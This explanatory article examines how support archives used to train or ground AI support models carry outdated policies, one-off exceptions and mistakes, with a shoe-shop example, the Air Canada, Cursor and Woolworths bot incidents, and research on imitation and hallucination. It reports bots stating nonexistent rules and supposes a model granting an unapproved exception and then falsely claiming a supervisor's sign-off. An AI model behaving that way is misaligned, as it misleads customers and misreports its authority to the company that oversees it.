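# Obsolete and improvised policies in customer-support logs used to train AI

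## What a support archive records and how models use it

A support archive is a company's store of past conversations with its customers. It contains chats, emails, transcripts of phone calls, and tickets, which are files that each group the conversations about one request. In each conversation, a customer asks about a refund, a bill or a fault, and an operator, a human employee, answers. Archives can cover many years. *FRAGATA* (2026), for example, presents a search system for 20 years of tickets from a supercomputing help desk.

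Companies now use these archives to build support models, AI systems that answer customers or draft answers for operators. The archives are useful because they hold thousands of real questions with the answers that experienced people gave. But many of those answers were right only for a time or only for one customer. An operator may have quoted a price that has since gone up, or waived a deadline for a customer who had been in hospital. A model that learns from the archive, or looks answers up in it, can repeat these answers as the company's current policy. Here "policy" means a rule, price or procedure that the company has adopted for a class of cases.

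### What a conversation leaves out

*Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026) describes the records of a computing help desk at Purdue University. One text field holds the whole thread: the user's problem, the staff's questions and replies, signatures, quoted emails and stray formatting codes. Other systems add labels. The ticket reports used in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), a project to improve troubleshooting manuals, have a title, status, severity and creation date, followed by the comments in order. An archive therefore records fairly well who wrote what and when, but much less well why the answer was right.

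An operator who writes "you have 30 days" has read or remembered a rule, but has no reason to tell the customer which version of the rule it was. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, which covers a support model they built for a bank's referral programme, where customers are paid for inviting friends. The programme's old replies don't record the source of each assertion, and a single reply can mix the programme's rules, facts from the customer's file and the operator's own knowledge of procedure. "Your bonus will arrive by Friday" (an invented reply) could be based on any of these.

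The customer's account record is often missing too. *Turning Conversations into Workflows* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a research dataset in which the return period depends on membership level: guests get 30 days with a receipt, silver members get six months, and gold members have no limit. If an operator writes "yes, you can still return those" four months after the purchase, the reply is right for a silver member and wrong for a guest. If the operator read the level off a screen and never typed it, the two conversations look the same in the log. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes training a support model for Meituan's food-delivery service Keeta, where a reply that suits one state of an order can be wrong in another. The team therefore treated a complete conversation, rather than a single reply, as the unit to learn from, although this helps only with facts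 that somebody wrote into the conversation.

Then there is the supervisor's approval. An operator who wants to make an exception may message a manager, get a yes, and tell the customer the good news. Zendesk, which sells help-desk software, has a feature for such exchanges called side conversations, and its software stores them separately from the main ticket thread. They can run over email, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and the company's own example is a question for the legal team that nobody else needs to see. When a customer of the support product Fin imports its Zendesk history, the side conversations stay behind, according to Fin's *Sync ticket/case history*. The import thus contains the exception without the permission. (A yes given across the desk leaves no trace in either system.)

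Operators have permission to look things up and do things that a support model cannot, as Stoianov and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both note of their own systems. A reply like "I've refunded the shipping" was true because the operator who wrote it had just issued the refund.

An archive does not reliably show how cases turned out, so a ticket marked "closed" is weak evidence that the last answer was correct. *RAFT* (2026), which describes a retrieval system for technical support, notes that some tickets close because the customer stopped answering or because somebody tidied up the queue, with no real investigation or outcome recorded.

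### An invented shoe shop

The following example uses round numbers to help distinguish the different kinds of bad material. The shop and everything in its archive are invented.

The shop sells shoes online. Its archive holds 12,000 conversations about returns, 500 a month for 24 months. For the first 18 months, which account for 9,000 of the conversations, customers had 30 days to return a pair. The shop then cut the period to 14 days, and the other 3,000 conversations come from the six months since. Under each rule, operators granted an exception in 5% of conversations. A customer who asks today how long the return period is should hear "14 days".

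Here are six things that operators at this shop wrote to customers, none of which a support model should now repeat as policy:

- "You have 30 days to send them back." This is a superseded policy, a rule that was once in force and that the shop has since replaced.
- "Return shipping is free." An operator wrote this during a spring promotion, which ended on 31 May.
- "It's day 41, but I'll take them back, since you were in hospital." This is a goodwill exception.
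- "The label page is broken, so just write your order number on the box." This is a workaround for a fault, and the shop mended the page two days later.
- "From the autumn you'll be able to return shoes in our stores." This is a promise about the future. The shop dropped the plan.
- "You can't return sale shoes." This is a plain mistake. The shop has always accepted them.

The shop adopted both the 30-day rule and the free shipping as rules for a class of cases (all returns, or all returns that spring). Each had an effective period, the dates between which a policy version applies. During that period, any customer in the class could rely on the answer, and any operator who gave it was doing the job properly. Those replies are wrong now only because they are out of date. A promotion usually has its end date fixed from the start, but nobody knew in month 10 that the 30-day rule would end in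 month 18.

The other four were not general policy during any date range. Even on the afternoon when the operator accepted a pair on day 41, another customer on day 41 had no right to the same treatment. The exception, the workaround and the promise are improvised commitments, each made by an operator in one case without a general rule behind it. The mistake differs because the operator meant to state the rule and got it wrong.

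Real help desks produce the same mixture. Barezi and colleagues quote a reply in which an engineer says he or she put one user in a standby queue and raised that user's storage quota. Other users can't learn from this reply what they are allowed to have. Another reply combines a temporary condition with a promise: "Geddes is under maintenance; we'll update you". Geddes is one of the university's computing clusters.

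The sorting is harder than the list suggests. If the shop's operators all accept returns that are a day late, month after month, this arguably becomes an unwritten policy at some point. Choubey and colleagues observe that companies often have no written version of the workflows their staff follow, so a reply with no document behind it may still have followed a settled practice. The more cautious term "unsupported claim" is therefore useful. It means a statement that the available documents and records do not bear out, but that may still be true.

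An old policy can still apply to some cases. A policy version is in force for a case if it applies on the date that matters for that case, which need not be today. For example, someone who signed a two-year phone contract in March may keep the March price after the tariff changes in June. An operator who quotes that customer the March price in July is then giving the correct answer.

A reader who had only the six sentences could not sort them. "Return shipping is free" and "You can't return sale shoes" are stated equally confidently, and the information needed to tell them apart (an announcement, an end date, the actual rule on sale shoes) is in another system or in someone's memory.

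### How the archive reaches a support model

The most direct use is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on chosen examples, here past replies. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives its purpose as adapting a model to a specific task or making it more useful in general. Each example pairs a customer's message with the operator's reply. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make it more likely to produce that reply when given that message. Barezi and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3-8B, on 11,244 pairs of questions and resolutions from Purdue's tickets. Their fine-tuned model receives only the question as input.

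In the simplest case, the shoe shop would train the model on 12,000 examples, each with a question as input, a reply as target and no date in either. After training, the 30-day rule isn't stored in one place where someone could correct it, because what the model learned from the replies is spread across its weights. The shop can retrain the model on better examples or put the current rule in the model's input, though the model may not follow it.

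A company can also mine the archive by having a model turn the conversations into help articles or standard operating procedures (SOPs, the written steps for handling a type of request). *AI Knowledge Assist* (Laskar, Bouvier Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pipeline for call centres that have no help articles yet. A language model extracts question-and-answer pairs from each call transcript and rewords them so they make sense on their own. The system then groups pairs with similar questions, and a model picks one or more representative pairs from each group. These go into the knowledge base, either directly or after a manager reviews them.

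Their illustration shows what information can be lost. An operator tells a caller that customers can return unused items within one month and used ones within a week. The resulting entry gives 30 days and 7 days as the refund policy, with no date or policy version, so one operator's statement on one call becomes a general statement by the company. The grouping step adds another difficulty because it compares only the questions. Two shoe-shop customers who asked the same thing in month 3 and month 22 would probably end up in one group with different answers, and the pairs would not show which answer is newer.

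Mining for procedures works similarly. Choubey and colleagues summarise the steps in each conversation, keep the conversations closest to the average for a given type of request, and have a model write the workflow from those. They use typical conversations because operators reorder, skip and merge steps, and the typical ones are less noisy. This should also filter out many one-off exceptions, but it does not protect against a superseded policy. In the shoe shop, the typical conversation dates from when the 30-day policy applied.

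An improvised step can also end up in a manual on purpose. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* prompts a model to compare the steps operators took with the documented ones, and counts tickets where operators had to improvise as signs of a gap in the documentation. *SiriusHelper* (2026), which describes an assistant for big-data platforms, uses a workaround as its worked example of turning a ticket into an SOP. A field had the wrong type and the editor only allowed renaming, so a user asked whether to rename the old field and add a new one. The engineer answered "Yes". The workaround is useful, and probably worth documenting, as long as the editor has that limitation.

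Some commercial products have a person review what the system drafts. Intercom, the company behind Fin, offers a feature that drafts short help texts from operators' conversations. Sher explains in *Use content from conversations* that a reviewer can edit each draft and then add or reject it. How many outdated or improvised policies the reviewer catches depends on whether they know the current rule, since a draft will read well whether or not it is correct.

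The remaining use is to search the old tickets, unchanged, when a new question comes in. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system draws on outside sources, such as a company database, while composing its answer. Retrieval grounding is a stricter form that fetches documents at answer time and requires the model to answer from them. Barezi and colleagues built two versions. One searches the university's current user guides. The other finds the five past tickets whose problems most resemble the new question and instructs the model to use only the resolutions in those tickets. Both versions ground their answers in retrieved documents, but an answer that faithfully follows its source is only as current as that source. Old tickets go out of date, while the guides are supposed to be kept current.

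Retrieval keeps each old answer as a separate item that someone can date, inspect or remove. Updating a retrieval system requires a new index, whereas a fine-tuned model would need new training. Intercom's Copilot, an assistant for operators, searches past conversations this way and shows where an answer came from. In *Copilot tips and best practices*, Sher tells operators to check the date, because a conversation from the last few weeks is probably still accurate but an older one calls for a second source. Quinn (2024), a customer, asked Intercom in *The ability to manually mark a previous conversation or answer as incorrect* for a way to mark single conversations "do not use", both when a new release had changed the answer and when an operator had told a customer something wrong in a one-off situation.

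These uses also affect one another. Fin's customer-facing agent answers from the company's knowledge base and does not treat old tickets as its source of truth. But the same product suggests improvements by comparing unresolved conversations with human operators' replies. If someone approves a suggestion based on an old reply, the reply can become a help article, and a support model that answers strictly from help articles will repeat it to customers.

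## Three public cases of support bots stating wrong rules

In the three incidents below, support bots run by an airline, a software company and a supermarket chain gave customers wrong rules. The causes are hard to trace because outsiders usually see the answer and the apology but not the material behind the answer. Nobody has shown that any of the incidents resulted from training on support conversations. The supermarket's case comes closest, because old written material did end up in its assistant. An old rule may also explain the airline's mistake, which led to a legal decision that bears on how companies should treat the promises in their archives.

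### Air Canada's bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight there from Vancouver. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to the airline's page on the subject, where the policy excluded requests made after travel.

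Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the ordinary price, applied for the refund within a week, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The two sides still couldn't agree on a refund.

The dispute went to the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. This requires a customer to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that the customer lost something as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants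 or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the bot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline cited its contract terms too, but never supplied the relevant part. Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to 812.02.

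The decision doesn't explain where the bot got its rule, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. Many accounts say the bot made the rule up, including PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), which groups the case with later errors by language models. But *A Word of Caution*, from the law firm McMillan, points out that the bot may have been a simpler program that matched keywords to prepared replies, in which case the error could have come from an inaccurate or outdated script. Moffatt's conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a scripted bot is more plausible here than it would be today.

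An outdated script is also plausible because Air Canada once had a rule similar to the bot's. Yiu (2002), posting as a company representative, listed the airline's terms in a frequent-flyer forum thread, *What are AC's rules on Bereavement Fares?* People on certain international flights who couldn't show a death certificate before flying could apply for a refund afterwards, within 90 days of the bereavement. An undated CTV News guide also lists after-travel refunds on international flights with a 90-day limit. It is probably from around 2017, because it shares a sentence with the policy text that SparseFlyer (2017) copied into another thread on the same forum, *Bereavement Fare*. In that thread, JB0591 (2017) thanked Air Canada for applying its bereavement policy after a trip. The post doesn't include the route, so this refund may have followed the rule or been a favour.

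The old policy doesn't exactly match the bot's answer or Moffatt's trip. Its limit ran from the death, whereas the bot counted from the ticket's issue date. Its refunds were for international flights, and Moffatt flew within Canada. Another possible source is Air Canada's *Refund Policy in Case of Death*, which covers unused travel and has a 90-day limit that runs from the return date on the ticket. A scriptwriter or a language model could have mixed up the two rules. Mint says in a later article on chatbot failures that "no such policy existed", but that is safe to say only of 2022. An outdated or muddled script seems at least as likely as pure invention, though only Air Canada could confirm it. If the script was outdated, the bot was repeating a version of a superseded policy, but that wouldn't show that anyone had trained it on old conversations.

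### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI programming assistant from the startup Anysphere, found that the software logged them out when they switched computers. One user wrote to customer support and got a reply from "Sam", who said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to a Reddit post quoted by eWeek. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the email described the logouts as expected behaviour under a new login policy.

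Sam was an AI bot, and the company had no such policy. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit that customers were free to use Cursor on several machines, that the reply was an error by a "front-line AI support bot", and that the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. By then the story had spread among programmers, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions.

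Here there is no sign of an earlier rule that the bot might have picked up. More likely, a customer asked why the logouts were happening, the bot had no correct explanation available, and the language model produced a believable one. The logouts were real, and some software companies do limit the number of devices. But this is an inference from outside the company. Truell's correction established that the rule was false, but not what the bot had read or learned before stating it, and the company did not reply when Goldman asked for comment. An operator could have guessed at the same explanation in an earlier email, which the bot then repeated, but there is no evidence of that.

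The difference between the Cursor and Air Canada cases affects the choice of remedy. An end date on a rule could keep a bot from repeating it after it expires, but not from stating a rule that was never in the company's documents. In the Cursor case, it would help to check that a current document supports the bot's answer and to send the question to a person when none does.

If a company stores its bot's emails alongside its operators' emails, a rule the bot invented can later appear as an example of how the company answers customers. Anyone cleaning the archive would need to know that "Sam" was a bot, which they could not tell from the signature alone. Customers' complaints might help to flag the bad replies, but only if somebody noticed the error and kept the correction with the original conversation.

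### Olive and its mother

Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, has used versions of an assistant called Olive since 2018. In February 2026 customers began to share accounts of odd conversations with it. One user quoted by RNZ (2026) gave Olive a date of birth and then had to listen to it say that its mother was born in the same year. Others complained of fake typing sounds and "fake banter", and one described Olive claiming to be a real person with memories of its mother's angry voice.

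According to a Woolworths spokesperson in Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, a team member had written the birthday remarks several years earlier as a way for Olive to connect with customers, although they looked like a language model's invention. Olive had since grown from a chatbot on the company's website into what Woolworths calls an "AI-empowered digital assistant", but The Sizzle reports that it still used pre-programmed scripts for some responses. A University of Sydney article (2026) suggests that something resembling a birthdate probably triggered a matching "fun fact" from an old decision tree, a fixed set of branches from customer inputs to prepared replies. That would explain the remarks about the birth year, though not necessarily every strange thing that customers reported.

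Of the three cases, this one is closest to the problem with archives. An employee wrote some lines for one version of a system, and a later version that worked differently was still using them years afterward. Small talk that may have seemed harmless in a simple chatbot became unsettling in an assistant that people could mistake for a person. This happened without anyone training a model on the lines. They were still stored as scripts, so Woolworths could easily find the birthday responses and remove them, whereas a model fine-tuned on them would have had no such entries to delete.

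Testers then found that Olive gave wrong prices for basic items. The article's author, whose piece also ran in Mint, asked for a product's price and got information about stock and pickup fees instead. The author treats the prices as a separate problem from the scripts. A language model has no access to current prices unless the company connects it to a live database, and it can still give outdated ones if that connection works badly.

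This is a reasonable general explanation, but it doesn't establish what went wrong inside Olive. A wrong price might be last month's price, the price of a similar product, or a guess. To find out which, one would have to compare Olive's answers with the shop's price history and with the data the model received for each question. The question has become more important since June, when Woolworths Group (2026) announced a major upgrade that lets Olive plan meals and point families to specials and cheaper substitutes. Olive can hardly identify specials and cheaper substitutes well if its prices are wrong.

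### Promises to one customer

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Moffatt for its chatbot's wrong answer, but the ruling did not make that answer the airline's policy. Air Canada's *Bereavement travel* page still excludes refunds for travel that has already happened, and a customer who reads that page today and then flies at full price can't use Moffatt's case to demand a refund. Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires an untrue or misleading statement, so the claim succeeded because the bot's rule was not the airline's policy.

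In the same case, a phone representative's estimate helped determine what Air Canada owed Moffatt, but it did not set the bereavement fare for anyone else. Moffatt had phoned the airline on the day of the first booking and said the representative had put the bereavement fare at about $380 for each flight. Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence of a different figure, so Rivers used $380, before taxes and charges, to calculate the damages.

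An operator's promise can have this effect even if the operator wasn't allowed to make it. Suppose the shoe shop had forbidden exceptions like the return its operator accepted on day 41. The customer might argue that the operator had apparent authority (the shop had led customers to believe its staff could decide such things). The customer might also rely on waiver (the shop gave up its right to insist on the deadline) or estoppel (the shop can't go back on a promise that someone has reasonably acted on). These arguments have different requirements, and their success depends on the facts and the country. But they all concern what happened between the shop and this customer, so a one-off promise doesn't help other customers who miss the deadline.

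Much the same reasoning applies to bots. A legal analysis on Mondaq separates a chatbot's authority to change a company's terms from whether a customer reasonably relied on its answer. A bot that can't change the terms can still mislead someone about them. A customer also has more reason to trust a specific payment deadline from a bot inside a logged-in account than a general remark on a public page. Warnings affect whether it is reasonable to rely on a bot, but they don't decide the question on their own. Woolworths, for instance, tells people who open Olive that it may make mistakes, but also promotes it as a convenient way to get information.

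*Moffatt* is a limited precedent because it is the decision of a Canadian small-claims tribunal, which courts in the United States don't have to follow. But its reasoning draws on ordinary ideas about care and reliance that long predate chatbots. In Australia, according to Inside Retail, a retailer can also face a claim, for misleading or deceptive conduct, if its bot promises too much on refunds or discounts, or tells shoppers that they have no right to a remedy when they do.

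An old promise can be worth keeping in a company's archive and still be a bad example to learn from. If the customer from day 41 comes back to ask about the refund, the operator or support model will need a record of what the shop promised. A record of payment doesn't establish what the policy was. Without the decision attached, Air Canada's payment to Moffatt would look in a log like a refund granted under a rule. The $200 coupon that the airline says it gave Moffatt as a goodwill gesture could mislead a model in the same way.

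An operator who makes an unauthorised exception commits the company to at most one customer, but a support model that learns the exception as a rule can offer it to everyone who asks. Each of those customers may then have a claim.

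## How fine-tuning turns old answers and one-off exceptions into general rules

A support model writes a reply by giving a probability to each possible next word. Fine-tuning raises the probabilities of the words that operators used, usually in several passes over the archive. No step checks whether the rule behind a reply still applies, or whether the operator had special permission to make an exception.

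When fine-tuning works well, the model closely reproduces how often each answer appears in the archive. If operators answered a question one way in 60% of cases and another way in 40%, the model that fits the data best gives the first answer a probability of 60%. The model learns p(answer | question), the probability that an operator in the archive would give this answer to this question, whereas the customer wants to know the company's current rule.

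### Averaging over old and new rules

The operators usually knew which version of a policy applied when they wrote their replies. If that version, v, isn't in the model's input, the learned probability is a sum over all the versions in the archive:

p(answer | question) = Σᵥ p(v | question) × p(answer | question, v)

Statisticians call this kind of sum a mixture. In each term, the first factor, p(v | question), is the share of conversations with this question that took place under version v. The second factor is how often operators gave this answer to the question while version v applied.

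In the invented shoe shop, 9,000 of the 12,000 conversations are more than six months old, from before the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14. Suppose for simplicity that every operator who stated the return period gave the one in force at the time. A model that learns the archive correctly then gives "30 days" a probability of 0.75 and "14 days" a probability of 0.25, so its most likely answer is wrong.

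How often customers get the wrong answer depends on how the system picks from these probabilities. If it always picks the most likely answer, it gives "30 days" every time. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it gives "30 days" 75% of the time. Many systems use a setting called temperature to get a result in between. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which raises "30 days" from 75% to 90%. The old rule can therefore be more common in the model's answers than it was in the archive.

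If the shop waits for new conversations to accumulate, a model retrained on the whole archive would keep favouring the old rule for another year. At 500 conversations a month, the shop needs 18 months under the new rule to collect 9,000.

The proportions also vary from question to question. If the shop started selling sandals after it changed the rule, every archived question about sandals dates from the 14-day period, and the model will probably answer it correctly. The same model may still say "30 days" to somebody who asks about boots. A tester who happens to try the newest products could easily conclude that the model knows the current rule. (Putting the policy version in the input would remove the sum altogether, since the model could then learn the answers for each version separately.)

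*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves a general form of this argument for programs that learn by copying a teacher who can see more than they can. In each situation, the best possible program does the average of what the teacher does across all the situations that look the same to the program. The proof assumes a program flexible enough to represent any behaviour that depends only on what it sees. A language model fine-tuned on a few thousand replies only approximates that, so the 75% for the shoe shop is a prediction about an ideal learner rather than a measurement.

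### What the operator could see

The same averaging applies to information that was on the operator's screen but not in the conversation. Suppose 100 customers of the shoe shop wrote that they had missed the deadline because of illness. A supervisor approved 60 of the returns and refused 40 in a separate system, and the operator replied accordingly. The training data leaves out the supervisor's decisions, so it contains only 100 similar messages, 60 of them followed by a yes. The model learns to accept such returns with a probability of 60%, and if it always gives the most likely answer, it accepts every one.

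*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) gives an example from a business-software company whose operators used an AI assistant. Customers who couldn't track their employees' hours on business trips needed technical help if they had the premium version and an upgrade if they had the standard one. When nobody has mentioned the version in the chat, a model trained on such chats can only rely on the mix of both answers in its training data.

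Copying a teacher doesn't teach a model to ask when it is in doubt. An example by Weihs and colleagues, called Poisoned Doors, helps explain why. In the version with four doors, the first has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The other three are unlocked. One hides a reward of 2, and the other two each hide a penalty of 2. The teacher knows where the big reward is and always goes straight to it. The student doesn't know, so it learns to open one of the three unlocked doors at random, for an average loss of two-thirds of a point. It would do better to work out the combination and take the safe reward of 1, but it has never seen anyone open the first door because the teacher never needed to.

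A support operator who lacks the information to answer can safely reply "Which version do you have?" or "I'll need to check that with a colleague." But operators who can see the customer's account have little reason to ask the first question, and they may consult a colleague without telling the customer. The archive then contains many confident answers and few examples of how to respond without the information behind them.

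Weihs and colleagues tested their ideas on navigation and coordination tasks in simulated worlds, not on text. They found that students learned better from teachers whose view of the environment was closer to their own. They propose that the student copy the teacher only where it could have reached the same choice from what it sees, and learn from rewards elsewhere. Stoianov and colleagues cite this work to explain why they didn't have their bank's support model simply imitate operators. About a quarter of the operators' factual claims lacked full support in the sources available to the model.

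A wrong statement can also affect the rest of the conversation. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's play. The records don't include the location, θ, which is equally likely to be either box. When the model has to choose, it gives each box the probability

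P(a) = Σ_θ P(a | θ) P(θ) = 1/2

and picks one at random, which is reasonable. The error comes afterwards. In all the records the opened box contained the prize, so the model, now reading its own choice as if it were the expert's, predicts the prize with certainty. The true chance is still one half. To get this right, the model would have to treat its own choice as an intervention, something that it did without knowing θ and that therefore carries no information about θ. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion.

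For the shoe shop, θ is the supervisor's approval. Suppose the model writes "I'll take them back" to a customer on day 41. Operators in the archive wrote that sentence when they had approval. If the customer then asks whether someone has authorised the return, the model is most likely to answer as those operators would, "Yes, my supervisor has signed it off." It would then have granted an exception without approval and falsely claimed to have it.

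This application is an inference from a toy problem. After modern chat models learn to imitate text, developers also train them in other ways, which may make the models more careful about such claims. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem shrinks when the input contains enough information to reveal the hidden fact. A support model that can read the approval record, for example, doesn't have to guess whether one exists.

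### Keeping only the satisfied customers

A company that knows its archive varies in quality may train only on the conversations that customers rated highly. This can favor conversations in which an agent made an exception, because customers like exceptions.

Operators at the shoe shop made exceptions in 600 of the 12,000 conversations, or 5%. Suppose 90% of the customers who got an exception were satisfied, compared with 55% of everyone else. Keeping only the conversations with satisfied customers leaves 540 with an exception and 6,270 without. The share with an exception rises from 5% to 7.9%.

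The increase from 5% to 7.9% is an average over all conversations, and it can be larger for the types of request where exceptions are concentrated. Suppose that all 600 exceptions went to people who asked to return shoes late, and that operators refused another 900 such requests. Operators then accepted 40% of late requests. If 30% of the refused customers still said they were satisfied, the filter keeps 540 acceptances and 270 refusals, which raises the acceptance rate to two-thirds. A model that gives the most likely answer would refuse late returns if trained on the unfiltered logs, but accept them if trained on the filtered ones.

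The filter can also favour a superseded policy if that policy was more generous. Suppose 60% of customers were satisfied under the 30-day rule and 40% under the 14-day rule, which gives the same 55% average. Leaving exceptions aside, the filter raises the old rule's share of the training data from 75% to 82%.

Repeating the procedure makes the problem worse. If the shop deploys the model and trains the next one on its conversations with satisfied customers, the 7.9% rises to 12.4%, and to 18.7% after another round. This assumes that each model makes exceptions as often as its training data did and that customers keep reacting the same way, though the shop's finance staff would probably notice the increase eventually.

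A remark by Ortega and colleagues about planning towards a goal suggests a more general risk in training on successful cases. The model learns what people did when things turned out well, but the good outcome may have depended on a fact the model can't see, such as a supervisor's approval. A model that always aims for a good outcome then acts as though it had that approval.

For the assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the developer fine-tuned a version of GPT on past conversations labelled with outcomes, such as whether the operator had resolved the problem and how long it took. The developer also flagged conversations by operators whom the software company considered top performers. The company surveyed its customers' satisfaction, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't name satisfaction among the training labels, so this system should not be taken as an example of the shoe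 shop's filter.

Its labels could still favour exceptions, since granting a request often ends a conversation sooner than refusing it. The operators typically earned bonuses for targets such as chats per hour and the share of problems resolved, which managers estimated at 20 to 40% of take-home pay. Operators with the power to settle a difficult case generously therefore had some reason to do so. But top performers probably know the current rules better than their colleagues, and many of the technical answers at a software company involve no concession. The study doesn't report how many exceptions the conversations contained, so the net effect is unknown.

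The company also had protections that a fully automatic system lacks. Operators saw the assistant's suggestions before the customer did and could edit or ignore them. The assistant linked to internal documentation and made no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation. Across 5,172 operators, access to the assistant increased problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. This is good evidence that a model can learn useful practices from an archive. But the study measured speed, resolution and customer satisfaction, which would not reliably reveal answers that pleased the customer but broke the company's rules.

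### Training on answers the model cannot check

The arguments so far rest on arithmetic and toy problems. In several experiments, researchers have trained real language models on statements the models had no basis for.

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three collections of human conversations that researchers used to train chatbots. The people in them had received a short text about the topic and were supposed to draw on it. Two linguists read 200 replies from each collection and judged whether the text supported each reply. They then judged replies from three models that the team had trained on the same collections. The table gives the percentage of replies that were at least partly unsupported.

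| Collection | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 81.2 | 68.5 | 36.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 81.5 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| TopicalChat | 63.9 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 65.2 |

In eight of the nine comparisons, the model made unsupported statements more often than the people it had learned from, though in two of those the difference was tiny. The exception was CTRL, a model designed to stay close to the source text, on Wizard of Wikipedia. But staying close to the text led to replies that did not respond to the conversation, often because CTRL copied large pieces of the text. The linguists classed 42% of its replies there as uncooperative.

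Dziri and colleagues suggested several causes for the increase but left them for others to test. One was their method for choosing words, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6, which keeps only as many of the most likely words as it needs to cover 60% of the probability. In the shoe shop example, this method would discard "14 days" because "30 days" covers 75% on its own.

These figures don't apply directly to support desks. "Unsupported" included true statements that weren't in the text, and more than half of the unsupported replies in each collection were opinions, feelings or personal experiences, which operators have less reason to share. The models were also tiny compared with today's. The study is best read as early evidence that a model can copy people's habit of going beyond their sources, and sometimes exaggerate it.

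In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how fine-tuning on new facts affects a model's existing knowledge. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S model short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and repeated each question many times with ten different sets of worked examples. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown to it. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that weren't in the training data.

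With half the facts unknown, the model answered 43.0% of the test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. With all of them unknown, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had reliably got right. The harm came late because the model learned the unknown facts slowly. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones, and removing the latter from the training data made almost no difference.

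This suggests that stopping training early would help with only some of the bad material in an archive. The facts in the experiment were isolated, like the storage quota that a Purdue engineer raised for one user. If training stops early, a model might never learn that quota. But thousands of replies repeat the shoe shop's 30-day rule, so a model would probably learn it within the first pass. Exceptions fall in between, since each concerns one customer but many use nearly the same words.

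Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions, but got 61.8% of those right, and longer training no longer reduced this accuracy. It therefore answered about 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43.0% without the replacement. This may still suit a support desk, because an operator can take the questions the model declines.

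Newer work confirms the basic finding on other models. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, used ordinary instruction data with long answers. They split each answer into single claims and questioned the base model about every claim to see whether it could recall it consistently. Then they built three training sets with the same prompts, in which the model knew all, half or none of the factual claims it had to learn to write. They asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The evidence supported 51.8% of claims from the model trained only on known claims, 39.5% with half of them known, and 39.1% with none. Most of the damage had thus already happened at the halfway point, whereas Gekhman and colleagues had found a roughly steady decline as the model learned more unknown facts. (The three sets differed in the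 number of claims per answer, which may explain part of the gap.)

The better accuracy came with many more refusals. The model trained on known claims refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the other two models, although all three training sets contained the same number of refusals. It also produced fewer supported claims in total. If a company removed everything its base model hadn't already learned from the training data, the resulting support model would probably give customers little information about the company.

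Such a filter would also be unsuitable for finding outdated rules, because a claim it classes as known may no longer be in force. A general-purpose model has no information about the shoe shop, so the filter would class both "30 days" and "14 days" as unknown. The result could be worse for a famous company. The base model's training data may include many websites that state the old policy and none that state the new one. A filter that kept known claims would then keep the old policy and delete the new one.

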